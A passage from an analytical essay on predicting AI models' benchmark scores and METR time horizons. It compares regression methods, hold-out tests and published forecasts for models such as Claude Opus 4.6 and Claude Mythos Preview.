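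*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against treating any of these scales as the true one. The size of a point on the ECI depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The same progress can therefore follow differently shaped curves on the ECI and on time horizons. A scale that measures capability imperfectly can still be used for prediction if it has a stable relation to the target, including among the strongest models, where data are scarcest.

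### When the target test changes

Even two versions of the same target can have different scales. Costa compared METR's original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with its larger successor, Time Horizon 1.1. Across seven systems with results on both, the slope between the base-2 logarithms of their horizons was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

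If one model's horizon was 16 times another's on the old suite, the gap was four doublings. Multiplying by 1.206 gives 4.82 doublings, so the gap on the new suite would be about 28-fold, or between 17-fold and 47-fold across the confidence interval. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 also widened, with GPT-5's horizon longer on the new suite and GPT-4's horizons shorter.

Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's earlier results. In their fit, one extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40. If Costa's slope is right, it multiplies the time horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 by about 86. An analyst who uses the old conversion to predict results on the new suite would therefore tend to underestimate the strongest models, even with perfect capability estimates. Raising every prediction by the same percentage wouldn't fix this, because the percentage error grows with capability.

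The size of the correction is uncertain. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single system explains the stretching. But the fit uses only seven systems, and noise in the old horizons would flatten the least-squares slope. Costa would prefer a method such as Deming regression once comparable error estimates are available for both suites.

Costa also calculated that the existing comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference with the same reliability would take about 23 systems for the two MMLU tests and 31 for the two time-horizon suites, assuming the noise and the spread of scores stay the same. At METR's recent pace of new results, reaching 31 would mean retesting many older models on each new suite. Evaluators could probably use fewer models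 if they chose them from across the full range of scores, because widely spaced points determine a slope more precisely.

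## Tests on scores that were already known

An analyst can test a prediction method without waiting for new models by hiding some known target scores, predicting them from the remaining data and comparing the predictions with the real values. Checking a method on the scores used to fit it shows very little about how well it predicts. Song and colleagues fitted a lasso regression, which gives most predictors no weight, to 14 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its average error was 0.00 points on the scores used to fit it and 2.8 points on hidden scores.

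### Which models to hide

In a random hold-out, the analyst fits the rule without some randomly chosen models, or without each model in turn (leave-one-out), and then predicts the scores of the models left out. In a strength hold-out, the analyst fits the rule to weaker models and predicts the scores of stronger ones. In a date hold-out, the analyst fits the rule to models released before some date and predicts the scores of later ones.

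A random hold-out reveals little about how well a method predicts the highest scores, because most of the hidden models are ordinary and the calibration set still contains models as strong as they are. Leave-one-out hides the leader once, but that one error hardly affects the average. If a method is off by 3.3 points on each of 13 models and by 10 on the leader, its average error is still only 3.8 points. Holding out the strongest or newest models can require the method to predict scores above any in the calibration set, as an analyst must do for a record-breaking model.

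The result of a strength hold-out also depends on whether "stronger" means a higher proxy score or a higher target score. The two generations in the earlier worked example show how much this matters. The table gives the average signed error for the hidden models, which is negative when predictions are too low on average.

| Models used to fit the line | Hidden models | Least squares | Variance-preserving |
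|---|---|---|---|
| Random three quarters | The other quarter | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom half by target score | Top 30% by target score | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| Bottom half by proxy score | Top 30% by proxy score | 0 | +1.04 |
| Older generation | Newer generation | −0.40 | 0 |

Sorting by target score makes both methods predict too low, because it flattens both lines and fills the hidden group with models that scored high on the target partly by luck. Sorting by proxy score leaves the least-squares line unchanged but steepens the variance-preserving line, which then predicts far too high. An evaluator could therefore make either method look better by choosing how to split the models.

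A date hold-out is the fairest of these tests because it matches the analyst's real task. To study the tail, the evaluator can look at the new models with the highest proxy scores, since an analyst would know those scores before anyone measured the target.

### Predicting a benchmark from 50 of its questions

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the largest strength hold-out in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They studied a simpler problem than predicting one benchmark from another. A new model answers only 50 of a benchmark's questions, which act as the proxy, and the analyst estimates its score on the whole benchmark.

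The tests covered 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with complete results for at least 84 models on each benchmark. In the random hold-out, each method was fitted to 75% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the strength hold-out, it was fitted to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. Each test was repeated 100 times.

The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, across all the benchmarks. The last column shows this error in the strength hold-out when each new model answered 200 questions.

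| Method | How it estimates the full score | Random models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Averages the score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sampling plus regression | Fits a regression to the answers on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random search plus regression | Tries 10,000 random samples and keeps the best | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
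| Lasso | Lets the regression choose the questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Double optimisation | Adjusts the choice of questions and their weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Principal components | Fills in missing answers from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Weighted anchor points | Picks representative questions and weights them | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points plus regression | Fits a regression to the representative questions | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
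| P-IRT | Fits an item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | Blends P-IRT with weighted anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | Corrects a random-sample average for question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the random hold-out, a simple method did nearly as well as any other. It uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, to predict models' full scores from their answers to 50 random questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, this cut the error of the plain average by 37%. Searching through 10,000 samples for better questions increased the reduction only to 42%, so choosing questions carefully mattered much less than using the regression.

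The same regression failed on stronger models, where its error was about three times that of the plain average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "benchmark prediction fails just when it is most needed." The extra error comes mostly from the regression not fitting the new models, rather than from chance in which questions were sampled, so adding questions can't correct it. Going from 50 to 200 questions reduced the plain average's error from 4.6 points to 2.0, but the regression's only from 13.6 to 11.1.

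These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. The predictions are much more likely to have been too low, because every hidden model was stronger than every calibration model and a penalised regression pulls predictions toward the calibration average.

Methods that rely mainly on the new model's own answers held up better. P-IRT estimates the model's ability with S-curves like those behind the ECI, and its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.1 points. AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts with the new model's average on the sampled questions. A regression then predicts which questions the model will get right, based on which ones the earlier models got right. With $n$ sampled questions out of $N$, the estimate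 is

$$\hat s = \bar s_{\text{sample}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar g_{\text{rest}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

where $\bar s_{\text{sample}}$ is the measured average and the two $\bar g$ terms are the regression's average predictions for the other questions and for the sampled ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark. The regression predicts 62% for those 50 questions and 55% for the rest, which suggests that the sample was easy, so the estimate drops to about 53%. If the regression consistently underrates a strong model, both predictions are too low by similar amounts and the error largely cancels.

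But AIPW's advantage was small. In the strength hold-out, its error was 12.6% lower than the plain average's with 50 questions and 2.3% lower with 200. The plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the sample also beats every other method in the random hold-out, but their averages don't support this. The best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had 3.3 with 100.

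The errors depended on which questions a model got right as well as how many. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often two models succeed or fail on the same questions than they would by chance. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The less similar a new model was to the calibration models, the larger the regression's error tended to be. A new training method could therefore make predictions worse even if it left the average score unchanged.

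This strength hold-out is harder than most real predictions. It leaves out the models between the weakest half and the top 30%, while an analyst predicting a new frontier model's score usually has scores for the previous leader. It also sorts models by target score, which makes errors larger, as in the worked example. The error for the next release is therefore probably smaller than 13.6 points, though larger than 2.9.

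The analyst's usual problem is harder in another respect, because someone predicting SWE-bench from GPQA has no sample of SWE-bench answers to use. Running 50 random SWE-bench Verified tasks may be worthwhile, since it would cost about $60 at the price given earlier. The sampling error would be several points, but it wouldn't be larger just because the model was new.

### PACE: 100 cheap questions for an agentic score

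Song and colleagues' PACE addresses that harder problem by predicting scores on four agentic benchmarks from items in 19 ordinary ones, which together contain nearly 60,000 items. The calibration data cover only 14 models, so a regression on all the items could fit the known scores in countless ways. PACE therefore selects items before fitting the regression.

PACE selects items by two rules. The first keeps the items on which models' scores have the strongest rank correlation with their scores on the target. The second also considers how much an item contributes to the main patterns of variation across the whole table of scores. PACE then reduces each set of selected scores to a few dimensions, makes a least-squares prediction from each set, and takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

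The known agentic scores are noisy because each comes from a few hundred tasks at most. PACE deals with this by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random, recalculating every model's score each time, and fitting the regression to all the resulting scores. This lowered the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 points.

Song and colleagues tested PACE by leave-one-out, and repeated the item selection each time without the hidden model.

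| Target | Average absolute error | Correlation of predicted and actual scores | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 points | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 points | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 points | 0.80 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 points | 0.78 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 points | 0.74 | 84% |

The average error is below 4 points, but the errors on two of the four targets are above 5. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest correlation, 0.61. At that correlation, the typical (root-mean-square) error can be at most 21% smaller than if the analyst had guessed the average score for every model. The errors on SWE-bench Verified are small mainly because the 14 models' scores were close together.

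SWE-bench Verified is a text-only programming test, yet 63 of its 100 proxy items come from a set of visual puzzles and a set of questions about web pages. Song and colleagues say these items were selected because they separate frontier models sharply. Some may also have been selected by chance, because with 60,000 items and 13 calibration models, some unrelated items will correlate with the target scores. Those items would not help predict the scores of a new generation of models.

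Leave-one-out is an easier test than predicting a new release. Eleven of the 14 models share a developer with another model in the set. When Claude Opus 4.6 is hidden, for example, the set still includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The averages don't separate the strongest or newest models from the others, or show whether predictions were too high or too low. They are good evidence that PACE can place a model among its contemporaries, which is useful for comparing versions of a model in training, but they don't establish how large the error would be for a model that outperformed all 14.

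### BenchPress: filling in a table of scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses public scores from far more models. Its table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 cells filled. The paper's tool, BenchPress, predicts the empty cells.

BenchPress converts percentages to logits and puts each benchmark on a common scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

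$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_m - \bar x) + (\bar x_b - \bar x) + u_m \cdot v_b.$$

The first three terms are the overall average, how well the model usually does, and how high scores on the benchmark usually are. The last term adjusts for the model's particular strengths, using two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. The program finds those numbers by penalised least squares and then converts the result back to a percentage.

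In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of every model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They compared 84 combinations of scale and method, and the 15 with the lowest median errors were within about 0.05 points of each other. They chose the median because it gives little weight to the largest misses, a few of which would have dominated the mean, but an analyst studying the tail needs to know about those misses.

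GPT-5.5 also predicted hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it didn't. Some of the advantage may come from memorized published results, so leaving a score out of the table doesn't necessarily hide it from a language model.

Two further tests deal with new models. In the first, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 27 models released in 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

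The improvement is partly an artefact, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 known scores, so revealing ten turns about a third of its errors into zeros. If the errors on the hidden scores follow a bell curve, their median would be about 9.6 points with one score revealed, 6.2 with five and 5.4 with ten. Revealing more scores still reduces the error, but by much less than in the published medians.

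In the second test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third's scores, using three known scores for each model. Predictions were more accurate when they fitted BenchPress to the middle third than to the oldest third. That supports replacing old calibration models with newer ones, although the middle third was probably also closer in ability to the newest.

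BenchPress predicted higher-scoring models more accurately than lower-scoring ones when scores were held out at random. This seems to contradict the strength hold-out, but the random hold-out left half of each strong model's own results in the table. Strong models' scores are also nearer the maximum, where the same error on the logit scale is fewer points. An error of 0.5 is 12 points for a model that scores 50%, but no more than 3 points for one that scores 95%.

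Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a middle period for the date hold-out because very early models would have had too few predecessors, while the latest releases could have been predicted from nearly the whole table. They fixed the period before looking at any errors, so they didn't choose it to make the tool look more accurate. However, the test doesn't cover what an analyst does, which is to predict the latest model from everything before it.

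The published errors are all absolute, so they don't show whether predictions were too high or too low. BenchPress could predict scores that are too low for new models, because it measures each score against the average of the models tested on the same benchmark. A frontier model tested mostly on new benchmarks, alongside other frontier models, will seem close to average. Its predicted scores on older benchmarks could then be too close to those benchmarks' averages, unless the last term in the formula corrects for this.

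### Forecasting the record at a future date

In an earlier study, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest score on a benchmark at a given date, rather than the scores of particular models. They compared two direct methods with four that use an intermediate measure of capability.

The direct, or one-step, methods fit an S-curve that predicts the benchmark score from either release date or training compute. They use only record-setting models, meaning models that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The two-step methods first fit a straight line that predicts a general capability score from date or compute, again using only record-setting models. They then fit an S-curve that predicts the benchmark score from the capability score, using all models.

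Pimpale and colleagues tried two capability scores. One was the first principal component of several benchmarks, and the other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

For the test, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date. On each of six benchmarks, they fitted each method to the first group to predict the second group's scores, then to the first two to predict the third's, and then to the first three to predict the fourth's. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, calculated only on frontier models.

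| Path from input to benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using a capability score as an intermediate step reduced the prediction error in three of the four cases. The test covered the highest scores, but it was small, with few frontier models in each group and some test periods of only about two months. It can't show how well the methods predict a year ahead.

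The two-step methods may also have a slight downward bias. Their second curve gives the average benchmark score for a given capability, while the record usually belongs to a model that scored above average for its capability. The direct methods avoid this problem because they fit the records.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 by predicting Elo from date and the benchmark score from Elo. They predicted 54% for models with a simple scaffold and 87% for the best available set-ups. The highest SWE-bench Verified score in Amin's data, which run into early 2026, was 80.9%. If those published scores are the right comparison, the 87% forecast was about six points too high. Claude Opus 4.7, which was out by May, has a listed score of 87.6%, so the forecast was early by a few months at most.

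Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. But they also assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, which makes forecasts too high if some of the tasks are faulty.

The 54% forecast is harder to check because developers don't usually publish results with such a simple scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. This 29-point difference is far larger than the gap between least squares and variance-preserving transfer in any of the earlier SWE-bench predictions, so calibration scores and new scores need to come from comparable set-ups.

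### A test of the two methods against each other

No published study appears to have compared least squares directly with variance-preserving transfer on frontier AI models. The studies in this section mostly use some form of least squares, often with a penalty that pulls predictions further toward the average. Their errors on stronger models are evidence that such methods can fail, but not that the steeper line from variance-preserving transfer would have done better. In the worked example with models sorted by target score, both methods gave predictions that were far too low.

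A direct comparison would hold out models by release date. With the proxy, target and scale chosen in advance, the evaluator would fit both lines for each new model using only the models and scores published before its release. The evaluator should also use the scores as they were at the time, since later corrections would add information to the fit that no analyst had then.

The test should include a predictive distribution built from the least-squares line and score each of the three questions separately. For individual models, the evaluator would report the size and direction of the errors, both for all new models and for those with the highest proxy scores. For groups of models, such as all those from one quarter, the evaluator would compare the predicted number of models above a threshold and the predicted maximum score with the actual values.

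Sample size is the main obstacle. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and every new model in the test is two standard deviations above average on the proxy. The two predictions then differ by 0.4 standard deviations of the target, and actual scores scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the same units. If one prediction is right on average, the evaluator needs about 18 independent models for an 80% chance of ruling out the other at the 5% significance level. The evaluator would need roughly 35 for the relation between GPQA and SWE-bench if the new models were as far above average as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same developer aren't independent, so the actual number needed is higher, and the five later models in Amin's data are far too few.

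Pooling many benchmarks would help. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have published their table with a release date for each model. After filtering, the August 2026 version has 4,905 scores for 129 models on 253 benchmarks. Many pairs of benchmarks in the original table had only 5 to 12 models in common, too few to fit either line well, so the evaluator would have to use the pairs with more models in common. Anything unusual about a model also affects all the predictions for it, so twenty targets for one new release would provide much less evidence than one target for each of twenty releases.

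## Predictions published before the measurement

An analyst who publishes a forecast before METR tests a model can't adjust the method to fit the result. A few analysts have published such forecasts of time horizons, usually by estimating a model's capability from benchmark scores and then using a fitted line to convert that estimate into a time horizon.

Epoch AI made the earliest of these forecasts, for three models released in late 2025. Mordi reports the figures in the online magazine AIgazine. *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025) gave the same figures on 14 December, five days before METR posted a result for any of the three. In February 2026, an independent forecaster made predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. In April, two analysts made very different predictions for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview: Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, and the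 statistical consultant Alexander Barry, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026).

| Forecaster | Model | Forecast | METR's result | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | 2.3–6.5 h |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5.2 | 3.5 h | 5.9 h | 3.2–14.4 h |
| Epoch AI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 h | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.7 h |
| February forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 h | 12.0 h | 5.3–65.8 h |
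| February forecaster | GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | 3.2–14.3 h |
| Donahue | Claude Mythos Preview | 16.4 h | at least 16 h | – |
| Barry | Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 h | at least 16 h | – |
| Donahue | Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | 2.7 h | 3.1 h | – |
| Barry | Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | 5.5 h | 3.1 h | – |

The METR results for the first five rows come from a copy Donahue made on 21 March 2026. Four of those five forecasts lie inside METR's confidence interval, and the fifth is just below it. The measurements are too uncertain to show which forecaster had the better method, but the larger misses show where such forecasts go wrong.

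### Epoch AI's December forecasts

Epoch AI predicted that Gemini 3 Pro would have a longer time horizon than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but METR found that it had the shortest of the three. The forecasts were 31% too high for Gemini 3 Pro, 40% too low for GPT-5.2 and 47% too low for Claude Opus 4.5.

Mordi reports that Epoch AI's fit had an $R^2$ of 0.92 and calls the fit very accurate. But the models' wide range of horizons makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach. If the horizons in Epoch AI's fit were as spread out as those in Donahue's data, a fit with an $R^2$ of 0.92 would typically be off by a factor of 1.6. METR's results for the three models are all within a factor of 1.6 of each other, so the fit was not precise enough to rank them.

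METR's change of task suite explains at most some of the errors. METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and measured Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 only after that. But it first tested Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the only one available when Epoch AI made its forecast. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that first result as 4 hours 49 minutes, so the forecast of 2.6 hours was about equally wrong on both suites.

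The main problem was probably the capability scores. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points on its index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the forecasts imply that Gemini 3 Pro was between 4 and 5 points ahead of Opus 4.5, while METR's results imply that Opus 4.5 was about 2 points ahead on the skills METR tests. Variance-preserving transfer could not have corrected the order of the two models, because any rising line predicts a longer horizon for the model with the higher capability score.

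### One more model changes the February forecast

The February forecaster, whose method Donahue cites, added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, including ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) and SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair tasks). The forecaster then fitted a line to predict the logarithm of the horizon from capability, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the more capable ones.

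The new models had very few published scores, with three usable ones for GPT-5.3 Codex and four for Opus 4.6. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 also scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the index, so the first fit gave it a much longer horizon than Codex.

The forecaster didn't trust that result, because developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do best. Anthropic had reported ARC-AGI-2 but not SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI released Codex almost immediately after Opus 4.6, and could have picked benchmarks on which it expected to win. The older models' scores came more often from independent evaluators. The forecaster therefore guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for Codex. A poll of the forecaster's followers gave averages of 7.9 and 8.7 hours.

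Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. These made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 relative to Codex. In a new fit dated 20 February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimate, at 11 hours, and Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Codex changed even though their scores had not. This happened because the index calculates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it, and few models had been tested on the new benchmarks.

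METR published its results on the same day. According to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), the horizons were 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for Codex. On 3 March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered them to 12.0 and 5.8 hours. Opus 4.6 still had about twice the horizon of Codex, so the first fit had predicted the leading model correctly and the fit with more data had not.

The forecaster's adjustment for selective reporting also made the forecast for Opus 4.6 worse. One model is little evidence against such adjustments, especially when METR's confidence interval for it is so wide. Donahue reports from earlier research that developers' own scores average about 1.1 percentage points higher than independent ones. That average doesn't reflect which benchmarks a developer leaves out, which was the forecaster's main concern.

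### Sixteen hours or forty for Claude Mythos Preview

Donahue estimated capability from the scores that developers publish for their own models, and matched it to METR's time horizons for 19 models. His preferred fit uses the 14 models released since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. It gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 16.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours.

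Barry used Anthropic's capability index, reading the values off a plot because Anthropic had not published them as numbers. His line fitted the known horizons with an $R^2$ above 0.99 and predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. He warned that METR's suite had too few long tasks to confirm the 50% horizon and suggested checking the 80% horizon.

METR posted its results on 8 May. The 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with Barry's forecast and close to Donahue's. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so Donahue's forecast was 13% too low and Barry's was 77% too high.

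In a later post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Barry replied that METR had tested an early version of the model from February or March. Anthropic's index value was for the version it launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, and Barry thought a similar gap in software engineering was plausible.

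Barry's reply also weakens the evidence for Donahue's forecast, because Donahue's capability score came from results for the launch version too. If that version had a much longer horizon than the early one, his forecast was too low and matched METR's result only by coincidence.

For Barry's original forecast to be right, the launch version's 80% horizon would have to be 77% longer than the early version's. At the usual rate of one doubling every four months, which Newsroom America also gives, that gain would take more than three months, but the two versions were at most a little over two months apart. The forecast could still be right, since a model can improve faster than the general trend late in its training, but the gain would have to be unusually large. METR would have to test the launch version to settle the question.

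Barry also revised his forecasts when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had calculated that model's index value from 11 evaluations, instead of the 25 it used for earlier launches. The values for older models had also changed, so Barry concluded that Anthropic had recalculated all of them, and he refitted his line.

| Model | 50% horizon, first forecast | 50% horizon, revised | 80% horizon, first forecast | 80% horizon, revised |
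|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h | 15.4 h | 2.6 h | 2.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 h | – | 2.8 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 h | 33.8 h | 5.5 h | 4.6 h |

The change in benchmarks lowered the 50% horizon forecasts for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview by 16% to 18%. Switching from least squares to variance-preserving transfer would probably have changed them by less than 2%, because the $R^2$ is above 0.99. Barry revised the 80% horizon forecast for Mythos Preview after seeing METR's result for the early version, and the revised forecast is still 48% above that result.

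Part of the disagreement between Donahue and Barry comes from the models used for calibration. Anthropic's plot shows its own models, while Donahue's table includes models from OpenAI and Google. A least-squares line through all 19 of Donahue's models gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 15.9 hours. A line through only the eight earlier Claude models, with the same capability scores, gives 27 hours. This difference accounts for more than half of the gap between 15.9 and 40.3 hours on a logarithmic scale.

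There is some evidence for fitting the line to Claude models only. A line through the seven Claude models released before Opus 4.6 predicts 13.2 hours for Opus 4.6, close to the 12.0 hours METR measured, while a line through all 17 models from before February 2026 predicts 8.3 hours. But the Claude-only line gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4.0 hours, about 30% above METR's result for the early version. The line through all 19 models gives 2 hours 46 minutes. Which calibration set is better therefore depends partly on how much the early version differed from the launch version.

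### Forecasts for later models

METR's tracker had no time horizon for Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. The newer suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 has enough long tasks to test forecasts of 15 or 20 hours. But Barry fitted his line to horizons from the older suite, so a result that differed from his forecast could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the suites have different scales.

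The strongest models allow only a looser comparison. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the working week that Faisal relays for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because both figures are rough and may refer to different models.

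Naam argues that such estimates greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's AI use, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from capability indexes are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference is that experts who know the work finish tasks much faster than the people METR times, by some estimates up to ten times faster.

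His criticism concerns what a METR time horizon means outside METR's tests. A forecast can predict METR's result correctly and still give little information about how long a task a model can handle inside a company. Predicting that would require forecasting success on real work and collecting calibration data for it, which so far exist only for a few companies.

### Refitting the 19 models

Donahue published his full table, so it is possible to compare the two lines on the same data. Across the 19 models, capability and the logarithm of the 50% horizon have a correlation of 0.97. The least-squares line doubles the horizon with every 10.7 points of capability. (Donahue's scale differs from Epoch AI's public one.)

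At Mythos Preview's capability score of 186.6, least squares gives a horizon of 15.9 hours and variance-preserving transfer gives 17.3 hours. Inverting an equation that predicts capability from the horizon would give 18.8 hours. Although Mythos Preview is 1.75 standard deviations above the average model, the first two forecasts differ by only 8% because the correlation is close to 1.

The 80% horizon has a slightly lower correlation with capability, 0.95. Least squares predicts 2 hours 46 minutes, and variance-preserving transfer predicts 3 hours 10 minutes, which is 4 minutes above METR's 3 hours 6 minutes. This is a good result for variance-preserving transfer, but it covers only one model, and the dispute over that model's versions applies here too.

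The table also allows a small date hold-out. The forecasts below come from lines fitted to the 13 models released up to August 2025.

| Later model | METR's 50% horizon | Least squares | Variance-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7 h | 3.3 h | 3.8 h |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 h | 4.1 h | 4.8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 4.4 h | 5.0 h |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 5.0 h | 5.8 h |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.8 h | 6.4 h | 7.6 h |
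| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 7.9 h | 9.4 h |

Variance-preserving transfer is closer for four of the six models, including Opus 4.6, the strongest. But it overestimates the horizons of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex by more than a quarter, so its average error is 14%, almost the same as the 15% for least squares. Both methods put Opus 4.6 well below its measured horizon. This is an easier test than a real forecast, because Donahue calculated the capability scores in 2026, with benchmark results that nobody had in August 2025.

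Even so, both lines do much better than Epoch AI's forecasts did for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. In Donahue's table, the three models' capability scores are within 3 points of each other, and Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest, which agrees with METR's order. The different capability scores probably account for most of the improvement.

Donahue found that a model's position on his scale differed by about 6 to 11 points depending on whether the scores came from its developer or from independent evaluators. Combining a developer's score for a new model with a line fitted to independent scores could therefore change the forecast by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He used developers' scores for every model except an older one that had none.

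The shape of the curve mattered even more. Donahue tried six shapes on all 19 models.

| Curve | $R^2$ | Median leave-one-out error | Forecast for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 h |
| Power law | 0.906 | 17% | 10.1 h |
| S-curve | 0.970 | 26% | 11.8 h |
| Two straight pieces | 0.972 | 18% | 16.8 h |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 h |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 h |

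The longest forecast is 3.5 times the shortest. The cubic has the highest $R^2$, yet it predicts a shorter horizon for Mythos Preview than METR measured for the less capable Opus 4.6. The cubic's leave-one-out error is almost the same as the straight line's, so that test did not reveal the problem.

The quadratic's forecast is high mainly because of the oldest models. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus all have horizons of 4 minutes, although their capability scores range from 85 to 112. The quadratic bends to fit this flat stretch and then rises more steeply at the top. When fitted to only the 14 newer models, the quadratic forecasts 16.1 hours and the straight line forecasts 16.4, so the choice of curve affects the forecast much less. Nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond Opus 4.6.

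Uncertainty in a single measurement can also change the forecast more than the choice between the two lines does. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the least-squares forecast for Mythos Preview would fall from 15.9 to about 14 hours, and if it were at the top, the forecast would rise to about 22 hours.

The choice of line matters more when an analyst has only one benchmark. Donahue's separate forecasts for Mythos Preview from six benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours, with a median of 10.5. The lowest came from GPQA, which had scores for 17 of the 19 models. Refitting those 17 shows that the scale of the scores had a large effect on the forecast.

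| Proxy | Correlation with log horizon | Least squares | Variance-preserving | Inverted equation |
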